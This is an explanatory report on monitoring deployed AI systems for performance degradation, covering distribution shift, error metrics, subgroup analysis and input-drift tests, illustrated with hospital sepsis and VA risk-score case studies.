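# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems: Signs of Degradation and the Risks of Retraining on Feedback

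## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to have degraded?

A deployed AI system has degraded when its errors or harms have risen beyond an agreed tolerance above the baseline measured at or before launch. This can happen even if the system passed every test before launch and nobody has changed the model. Developers use past data to build and test systems that warn hospitals of infection, help banks decide on loans or answer companies' customers in a chat window. The systems then run for months or years among patients, borrowers and customers who may differ from the people in that data. Monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour during this period, first to establish whether it has degraded.

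The Epic Sepsis Model is a good running example because its history is on record. It warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the medical-records company Epic Systems supplies it to many US hospitals. The model turns a patient's data into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, a physician who chaired the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's wards set the alert to fire at a score of 6. The true outcome, or label, is whether the patient developed sepsis.

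### A baseline plus a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned this idea of degradation into a statistical test. Each prediction gets a loss between 0 and 1, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the system's risk. Write R₀ for the risk under baseline conditions, Rₜ for the risk in period t after launch, and ε for the tolerance. The system has degraded if at some time t

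(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t > R₀ + ε

The left side is the running risk, the average over all periods since launch. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and treats a breach as grounds for stopping the system or retraining it on newer data.

Suppose a sepsis model was wrong for 10% of patients at launch and the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points, so the threshold is 15%. If the error rate stays at 10% for a hundred days and jumps to 20% on day 101, the average since launch does not exceed 15% until after day 200. This average smooths out bad weeks, but a long good record can also hide a recent failure, which is a reason to look at shorter windows as well.

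With a tolerance of five percentage points, a system with a baseline error of 2% could more than triple its error before anyone had to act. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also allow a relative tolerance, with an alarm when risk exceeds (1 + ε) × R₀, and a fixed floor, with an alarm when, for example, accuracy falls below 80%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that in medicine the threshold should reflect a clinically meaningful drop. It also warns that an average over all patients can hide a decline in one group of them.

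The true risks in the formula can only be estimated from samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore compute a cautious upper limit for the baseline risk and a cautious lower limit for the current one. The alarm goes off only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. These limits remain valid however often someone checks them, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the user picks in advance, say 5%. Running an ordinary significance test every morning gives no such assurance, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With few labelled cases, the limits are wide, and a system can be well past its tolerance before the alarm goes off. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the system hasn't degraded, particularly in the early weeks.

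People still have to decide which errors count, how heavily to weight them, and how large an increase in loss is too much. For a chatbot, the loss might be 1 whenever a reply breaks a stated rule, and the same formula would then measure a rise in harms instead of wrong predictions.

### Three kinds of shift

Most explanations of degradation begin with distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it now receives. Let x be a patient's inputs (temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results) and y be the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for a patient with given inputs.

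- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A city hospital takes over rural practices and its mix of patients changes, but a patient with a given set of readings runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same. Sepsis becomes more common in winter, but septic patients look as they always did.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. The same readings now call for a different answer.

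A hypothetical example shows the difference between label shift and concept shift. In a group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Fever occurs in 80% of the septic patients and 10% of the others, or 40 and 95 people, so about 30% of patients with fever have sepsis. If sepsis becomes twice as common, the counts become 80 and 90, and 47% of patients with fever have sepsis. This is label shift, because fever is still eight times as common among septic patients as among the others. If instead the number of septic patients stays at 50 but a new virus gives fever to 40% of the others, the counts become 40 and 380, and less than 10% of patients with fever have sepsis. This is concept shift, because fever is now much weaker evidence of sepsis, and a model that learned the old relationship will raise many false alarms.

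The example also shows that the textbook categories overlap. Label shift changed P(y|x) too, from 30% to 47%, only because the disease became more common. Definitions of concept shift differ on such cases. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift, while Dolin and colleagues also require P(x) to stay fixed. The virus example doesn't meet that condition, since far more patients now have a fever. It seems most useful to reserve "concept shift" for changes that go beyond how common the outcome is. Real events often combine different kinds of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an epidemic can raise the number of cases while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter the symptoms.

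None of these shifts amounts to degradation in itself. A model that separates sick from healthy patients by a wide margin may still work well on a new mix of patients, and Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend that monitors ignore such benign shifts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that accuracy and precision (the share of alerts that turn out to be real) change with the prevalence of the outcome even when the classifier works exactly as before. When winter ends in the example above, the share of fever alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 30%, which looks like a failing model on a dashboard. The extra share of false alarms burdens nurses, but retraining the model to recognise sepsis better would be the wrong response.

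### Four causes

The kinds of shift describe only what happened to the data. Sorting the causes separately helps a hospital work out why it happened and whom to call.

The first is that the world changes. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts and says that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This has become a standard example of degradation, but the published evidence is weaker than one might expect. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems. The share of patients who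 set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. But the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a sound model would also have flagged more of them. Switching off the alerts may well have been right, since nurses could not keep up with them, but these figures cannot establish whether the model's error had passed a tolerance above its baseline.

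Changes in software and data pipelines attract less attention and may matter more. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a routine update to a hospital's records system can redefine a variable that a model depends on, and how a model built on one edition of the international disease codes can fail in a hospital that has moved to the next. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four hospital AI systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their alert thresholds. In all four, the predicted risks drifted away from observed outcome rates. The drift was much more strongly associated with operational changes, such as vital signs or laboratory results missing when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. For a model that predicts deterioration on the ward, the standardised association was −0.42 with missing inputs and −0.05 with patient demographics.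 These are correlations from a single organisation and do not prove cause. Still, they suggest checking software and data pipelines first, especially since correcting a technical error that followed a change in information systems can sometimes restore performance without a new model, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

The rules, or what they mean, can also change. The fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual grouped several conditions under the new heading of autism spectrum disorder, so models that relied on the old diagnoses needed updating. Definitions of sepsis vary between hospitals and over time, so the correct answer for the same patient can change. A hospital also can't use an error rate measured under the old definition as a baseline for one measured under the new. Similarly, when a chatbot's operator rewrites the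 content policy, a reply that was acceptable last month can become a violation.

Finally, people adapt to the system or to the incentives around it. Finlayson and colleagues report that documented diagnoses of sepsis rose where insurers paid more for sepsis than for other causes of death. They also cite breast-cancer screening software that radiologists relied on so heavily that they became worse at spotting disease themselves. In such a case, the software's own error rate could stay flat while patients' care got worse, so whether the system appears to have degraded can depend on whether one measures the model alone or together with its users. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes how fraudsters deliberately change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest transactions, which produces concept shift with little or no visible change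 in the inputs. A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs shape the data later used to judge or retrain it.

### Why the true outcome is often missing

The definition of degradation requires true outcomes, which are hard to get after launch and often come late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the typical wait was one to three days for a transfer to intensive care, three to 14 days for a diagnosis of sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in specialist clinics. Card fraud is discovered days or weeks later, when customers notice strange charges, and insurance claims can take years. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. He estimates that banks can take six months or more to confirm a problem after first suspecting it, including the time they need to test and approve any change to their software.

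Other outcomes are only partly observed. Prati and de Faria give the example of lending, where the bank learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. It can count its bad loans but not the reliable borrowers it turned away, so an error rate computed from accepted applicants alone may be very inaccurate for applicants as a whole.

Some outcome data never becomes available. A specialist could review each scan or chatbot reply, but specialists are expensive, and many open-ended questions to a chatbot have no agreed reference answer to check against. Dolin and colleagues describe outcome data after launch as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

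Monitors therefore rely on substitutes. The most immediate is the input data, which an operator can compare with pre-launch data as soon as it arrives. Another is estimated error, which analysts derive from the model's confidence scores or, as Zhang and colleagues do, from a second model's predictions of the outcomes, corrected with a small number of true outcomes. For systems that must follow rules, monitors can use the violation rate, which is the share of outputs or actions that a detector judges to break a stated rule. The detector may be a classifier, a language model or a person. User feedback is another substitute, and includes ratings, complaints, and reports like those of the Michigan nurses, which reached the hospital's management before any study had counted the alerts. Each of these substitutes tracks degradation only under some further assumption, which can fail at the same time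 as the system.

### What practitioners say they lack

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. It draws on three workshops in the spring of 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

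- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs reliably
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws and policies
- large-scale impacts: what it does to people's wellbeing more widely

The result is a catalogue of expert opinion, so it does not show how common each problem is. The literature search also stopped in June 2025 and leaves out more recent methods such as that of Zhang and colleagues. But several of the complaints concern parts of the definition above. Participants wanted to know how to establish performance baselines and the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. Without these, R₀ and ε have no values, and calling a system "degraded" is only an impression. Participants also reported lacking trusted outcome data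 to check systems against. They found drift hard to detect, and one asked how to tell "when a model becomes stale".

Monitoring of compliance appears even more limited. Participants said that many organisations do not track violations of their own terms of service, even those as serious as using modified models to generate child sexual abuse material. Rao and colleagues also cite work showing that developers disclose little about how they respond when users break the rules. A company that does not count violations has no baseline rate, so it could not show that violations had increased.

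The remaining gap is research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. Rao and colleagues use the term more broadly than the statistical literature does, covering how users change their behaviour around a system as well as how their feedback returns to training. One participant called the loop a factor "we're not thinking about enough". Another asked how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model. The survey lists no settled practice for this.

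## Which performance figures reveal a decline when the true outcomes are known?

Once the true outcomes arrive, a hospital can compare them with the model's predictions. It still has to choose a measure of error, and the common measures often disagree about whether a system has declined. The hypothetical group from the previous section, in which 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, gives a simple case. If nurses treat every fever as an alert, they flag 40 of the 50 septic patients and 95 of the other 950. Four measures follow from these counts:

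- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the rule classifies correctly: (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the rule flags: 40 / 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of the other patients that it leaves unflagged: 855 / 950, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis: 40 / 135, or about 30%.

Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. A rule that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate in this group but would miss every case of sepsis. The table shows how the two changes from the previous section affect all four measures.

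| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 89.5% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Sepsis becomes twice as common | 89% | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| A new virus gives fever to 40% of the other patients | 61% | 80% | 60% | 9.5% |

Only positive predictive value changes much when cases double. The virus lowers all four measures except sensitivity, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity would miss the decline.

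Lower prevalence can also make a system look worse on its first day of use than it did in testing. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, positive predictive value is 90% in a test set where half the patients are ill, but about 8% in a clinic where one in a hundred is. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, reviews research that treats such a change in prevalence as a separate problem. The change affects the model's probabilities, the choice of threshold and the assessment of performance. A baseline for positive predictive value therefore needs to come from patients like those the system will be used on.

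### Ranking and probability

Most medical models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alert. Two further measures assess the scores directly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk develop sepsis.

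The crudest check of calibration divides the number of observed outcomes by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others, so analysts also compare observed and predicted outcomes within bands of predicted risk. Even a clear trend in the ratio can have more than one explanation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for which the ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of monitoring. This could mean that the model had started to overestimate risk, or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

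AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a bank's model began to estimate every borrower's risk of default at half its true value, its AUROC would stay the same while the bank charged too little interest. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven modelling methods on national data from veterans' hospitals and found that all seven kept their ability to rank patients while their calibration deteriorated. Error rates may not reveal poor calibration either, because a model can become overconfident with no change in accuracy (*When Your Model Stops Working*, 2026).

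The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number, but it also depends on prevalence. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If 10% of patients have the outcome and a model gives everybody a 10% risk, it scores 0.09. If prevalence falls to 5% and the model gives everybody 5%, it scores about 0.05, with no more skill than before. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the opposite case, a worse Brier score that coincided with a higher default rate, and does not treat it as evidence of drift by itself. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing ranking and calibration separately, together with clinical utility, meaning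 whether the model leads to better decisions on average.

### The CAN score

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to estimate which of its primary-care patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version that the VA fitted to 2016 data and launched in January 2019. They recalculated its scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with outcomes the following March, which gave 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. The score is a percentile from 0 to 99, and the main analysis counted veterans at 90 or above as high risk, so the model flags the top tenth every year, however sick or healthy veterans are overall.

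The first four rows below are figures from the study, given as shares of all veterans scored. The study also reports prevalence, and the other rows are calculated from the first four.

| | December 2016 scores | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and had the outcome | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, but did not | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Not flagged, but had the outcome | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, and did not | 88.05% | 88.45% |
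| Prevalence of the outcome | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Accuracy | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.2% | 14.2% |

Accuracy is identical to two decimal places because correct flags fell by 0.40 percentage points and correct decisions not to flag rose by the same amount. But positive predictive value fell by four percentage points, more than a fifth of its original level.

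Nearly all of this fall comes from lower prevalence. Positive predictive value equals sensitivity times prevalence, divided by the share of people flagged. If sensitivity had stayed at its first-year level of 48.4% and only prevalence had changed, positive predictive value would have been 0.484 × 2.97 / 9.99, or 14.4%, which accounts for 3.8 of the 4.0 points. The 18,288 additional false positives that Kolla and colleagues report have much the same cause. The list has a fixed length, so when fewer veterans enter hospital or die, more places go to people who do neither.

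About two thirds of the fall in positive predictive value occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, although Kolla and colleagues emphasise the pandemic. The 90-day follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 was only starting to fill American hospitals. The study's two shorter comparison periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, leave out the change between 2018 and 2019. Something besides the pandemic probably lowered the outcome rate, perhaps a change in care or record-keeping, but Kolla and colleagues do not identify it.

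Changes in the model's inputs are a less convincing explanation. Nineteen inputs, including office visits, telehealth, hospital admissions and laboratory results, shifted markedly over the whole period. The article's abstract lists such variables as significant contributors to the drift. But when the researchers refitted the model to the 2016 data without these inputs, the decline was just as large on every measure, as one would expect if prevalence was the main cause.

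They also retrained the full model on data from 2018 and 2019 for comparison, but the article's main text gives no result for that version. To bring positive predictive value back to 18.2% while still flagging a tenth of veterans, a retrained model would have had to identify 61% of those who later entered hospital or died, up from 48%, which seems a large improvement to expect from data two or three years newer.

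### Degradation for whom?

Whether the CAN score degraded depends on which errors count. If every wrong classification counts equally, the error rate was 10.13% in both years, so a monitor based on that loss would have shown no decline. A manager with room for a tenth of veterans on a care programme would also have seen little decline, because the list still included 48% of those who would soon enter hospital or die. But of the people staff called from that list, 14 in every 100 would have had one of those outcomes, down from 18.

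The model's probabilities became less accurate. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and the last year, while the observed rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so by the end the model overstated the average risk by about a quarter. Kolla and colleagues found a stable AUROC but poor calibration among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, where the predictions matter most. Recalibration could correct this by adjusting the probabilities without changing their order, so the list of flagged veterans, which depends only on rank, would stay the same. A shorter list would contain a higher proportion of real cases but miss more of them.

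Officials who never look at individual scores can also be misled. The share of high-risk veterans receiving a palliative-care visit, which the VA tracks, hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, going from 2.9% to 2.8%. But the share of those visited who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, warned that such a stable figure could mislead policymakers about the quality of care. He also said that palliative care can help people who are not about to die, so visiting a false positive is not necessarily a waste. Good care might have kept some of the flagged veterans out of hospital.

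### When the number of alerts rises

The Epic Sepsis Model issues an alert when a patient's score reaches a fixed threshold, rather than for a fixed share of patients, so the number of alerts could change when COVID-19 arrived.

Wong and colleagues counted a 43% rise in alerts, from 953 to 1,363 a day, which could have happened whether or not the alerts became less accurate. Suppose that 20% of the earlier alerts were correct, or 191 a day. If 20% were still correct afterwards, the model was finding about 80 more cases a day. If the number of correct alerts stayed at 191, positive predictive value had dropped from 20% to 14%. Alert volume is therefore a poor measure of whether the model still works, though it is a good measure of the burden on nurses. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts might not have suited COVID-19 patients, since many hospitals had built their response around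 bacterial sepsis.

Even when outcomes are known, a model's measured performance depends on what a hospital counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first used one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. AUROC was 0.86 and positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated the model's predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each. On the same data, AUROC fell to 0.62 and positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals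 do, AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance.

The researchers argue that the first method overstates the model's performance because it uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to evaluate. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. For monitoring, using the same method throughout matters more than using the best one. A hospital that measured its baseline per stay and its later performance per hour would record a sharp drop even if the model performed as well as before.

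### A tool that stayed stable

Models do not always decline, even in difficult conditions. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model at Amsterdam's university hospital that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will reveal bacteria. It ran from October 2021 to September 2022 without showing doctors its predictions, so it could not influence the outcomes used to judge it. Over 3,035 visits its AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, and 13.4% of cultures were positive, compared with 11.5% in training.

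The researchers used control charts, a tool from factory quality control. A control chart plots a monthly figure with limits above and below its average, based on how much the figure usually varies. A point outside the limits suggests a change that chance does not easily explain. All the monthly points for AUROC and the Brier score stayed within the limits.

This is encouraging, but the test was not very sensitive. Monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, and with so few positives, a model with a true AUROC of 0.78 can easily score anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88 by chance. The limits had to be wide enough to allow for this, so a lasting decline to 0.72, for example, could have taken many months to detect. The stable Brier score of 0.10, which Schinkel and colleagues treat as a sign of good calibration, is low largely because positive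 cultures are rare. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.4% would have scored about 0.12. The rate of positive cultures also stayed within its normal range all year, so the study did not test the tool against the kind of fall in outcome rate that sharply reduced the CAN score's positive predictive value. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be sure how the tool would perform under a larger change.

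### What averages hide

Suppose a model serves 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, and is wrong for 10% of each group at launch. A year later, its error rate has fallen to 9% in group A and risen to 25% in group B. It now makes 81 + 25 = 106 errors, so its overall error rate has risen from 10% to 10.6%. An alert that allows the overall rate to rise by five percentage points would not trigger, even though errors in group B have more than doubled.

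In tests, the performance of Epic's second sepsis model varied by age. The AUROC was 0.86 overall and close to that for patients under 34 and those aged 34 to 69, but it was 0.75 for patients over 69. The model flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis in this oldest group, compared with fewer than 1% in the youngest. The oldest group also had more than half of all sepsis cases. Differences between men and women were small, so a hospital that compared performance only by sex would have missed the problem.

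A model's performance can also decline faster for one group than for another. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built models of complications after surgery from 2013 data and tracked them for ten years, using 1.7 million operations on veterans in all. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened, while the gap in calibration narrowed because the model's calibration got worse for men. Anyone monitoring only the calibration gap would have counted this as progress toward equality. It seems better to set a tolerance for the model's performance in each group as well as for the gap between groups.

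An average can also exaggerate a decline. Vanderbilt's model for predicting suicidal thoughts and attempts initially flagged a median of 19 patients for each one who went on to have them. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, just after the hospital extended the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient it was still 22, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. The larger number may still matter to a clinic deciding whether the screening is worth the staff time, but it does not show that the model had stopped working for the original kind of patient.

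Checking many groups creates two statistical problems. The first is that small groups give noisy estimates. Women accounted for only about 9% of the operations in the surgical study, and some of the initial comparisons between the sexes were too uncertain to interpret. The second is that more tests produce more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, address both problems by having experts decide in advance how large a group and how large a decline would matter. Their method then searches one part of the data for a badly affected group and uses a separate part to test whether the decline is real, so it can find groups that nobody thought to check.

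The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, built at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points, but the method found a group, 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, for whom it fell by 15.4 points. If that group was about as common at the old hospital, the remaining patients saw practically no decline. The analysis pointed to one input, the number of earlier emergency department visits, and the researchers discovered that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the method no longer found a significant decline due to changes in the inputs.

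## Does a change in the incoming data mean the system is failing?

The readmission model's problem came largely from one input, and comparing that input at the two hospitals could have revealed the problem before anyone knew which patients would return. Many organisations therefore monitor inputs for early warning. But when inputs change, which is usually called input drift, a system's error may rise, fall or stay the same.

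### Four common tests

All four tests compare a reference sample, often the data on which developers built the model, with a recent one.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those in the data behind a credit model. It handles one input at a time. An analyst divides the input's range into bins, finds the share of cases in each bin in the old data (q) and the new data (p), and adds up over the bins:

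PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A bin contributes nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount otherwise. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into four age bands with equal numbers of patients, and a year later its patient population is older.

| Age band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 40 to 59 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
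| 60 to 74 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 75 and over | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |

The total is 0.105, which by the usual convention is a small change, just large enough to investigate. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not the other, so analysts may need to merge bins first.

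The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples without sorting their values into bins. For every value of the input, it takes the share of cases at or below that value in each sample, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, 50% of the old patients but only 35% of the new ones are under 60, a gap of 0.15. The analyst then compares the largest gap with what chance would produce if both samples came from the same population. The test needs values with a natural order, so it does not suit an input such as whether a customer applied by phone, online or at a branch. It also handles only one input at a time, so a model with 20 inputs needs 20 tests. A common precaution against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which here means running each test at a significance level of 5% / 20, or 0.25%.

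Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases, with all their inputs at once. It requires a similarity function, or kernel, that gives 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If nothing has changed, an old case resembles a new case as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one sample, 0.58 within the other and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the analyst pools the samples, splits the cases at random into two new groups and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. The shift is significant at the 5% level if no more than about 5% of these random splits give a value at least as large.

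The remaining test is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The analyst labels every old case 0 and every new case 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of old and new cases, accuracy should stay near 50% if the two samples come from the same population. With 1,000 test cases, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

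An analyst can also use this test to see what has changed, by looking at the cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets supposedly came from a random split. Their tests found a difference between the two sets, and many of the most unusual images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. By their check, the difference did not harm digit recognition.

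### Text and images

For images and text, analysts use embeddings, because it makes little sense to put single pixels or words into bins. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each item, such that similar items get similar numbers. MMD and the classifier test work on embeddings directly. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can run on each number separately, with a correction for the many tests. For the PSI, an analyst can sort the embeddings into clusters and treat each cluster as a bin. A company could then see, for example, that questions about a new product had grown from 2% to 10% of its chatbot's traffic.

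Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, reduced each chest X-ray to 512 numbers and compared old and new images with a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also ran the test on the diagnostic model's scores for 14 findings. Rabanser and colleagues had earlier compared several such representations on digits and small photographs, using many kinds of simulated shift. In their comparison, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's own outputs did best overall. With 100 new images, these tests detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 21% for a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 67%. Testing the outputs is also convenient, because anyone who runs a classifier already has them. But any such summary discards information, and a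 test cannot detect changes in what the summary leaves out.

### The same index, different errors

The overall error rate is the average of the error rates in each bin, weighted by each bin's share of cases. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong for 10% of patients in every age band. When the patients get older and the PSI reaches 0.105, the overall error rate is still 10%. If the error rates were 4%, 8%, 12% and 16% from the youngest band to the oldest, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 11.4%. If the order were reversed, it would fall from 10% to 8.6%. The PSI is 0.105 in all three cases because its formula includes nothing about the model.

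Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift of this kind in a collection of photographs of 100 objects. They trained a classifier on views from one side and gave it views from the other. Their tests easily detected the change, but the classifier recognised the objects as well as before.

The index can also be zero while a model fails. Suppose a lender's model predicts which customers with missed payments will catch up. It predicts that customers in the top two of four income bands will catch up and those in the bottom two won't, and it is right for 90% of customers in each band. Then interest rates rise, and only half of the customers in the top two bands catch up. The model still predicts that all of them will, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 30%. Incomes have not changed, so the PSI for income is zero. This is concept shift, which no test of the inputs alone can detect if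 the inputs stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar warning about debt-collection models, whose inputs may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for customers to pay.

### Sample size and the customary cut-offs

For two samples of n cases each, a gap is significant at the 5% level in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is about 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample, 0.06 with 1,000, and 0.002 with a million. A hospital that compared 100 old patients with 100 new ones would probably miss the change in ages above. A bank with a million customers in each sample would get an alarm for a gap of a quarter of a percentage point.

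In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a bank's customers were men when it built its model. If 50.5% of 100,000 customers are men at the next review, the test rejects stability, with a p-value of 0.15%. Hardly anyone would want to rebuild a model over such a small change, and its PSI is only 0.0001.

Small samples cause more trouble with images. Kore and colleagues gradually replaced part of a sample of X-rays with X-rays of men. With 500 images per sample, the test did not find a significant shift even when they had replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it found one once they had replaced 40%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, so the test would not give it an early warning.

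Users of the PSI mostly rely on fixed cut-offs instead of significance tests. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The cut-offs vary a little between sources. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

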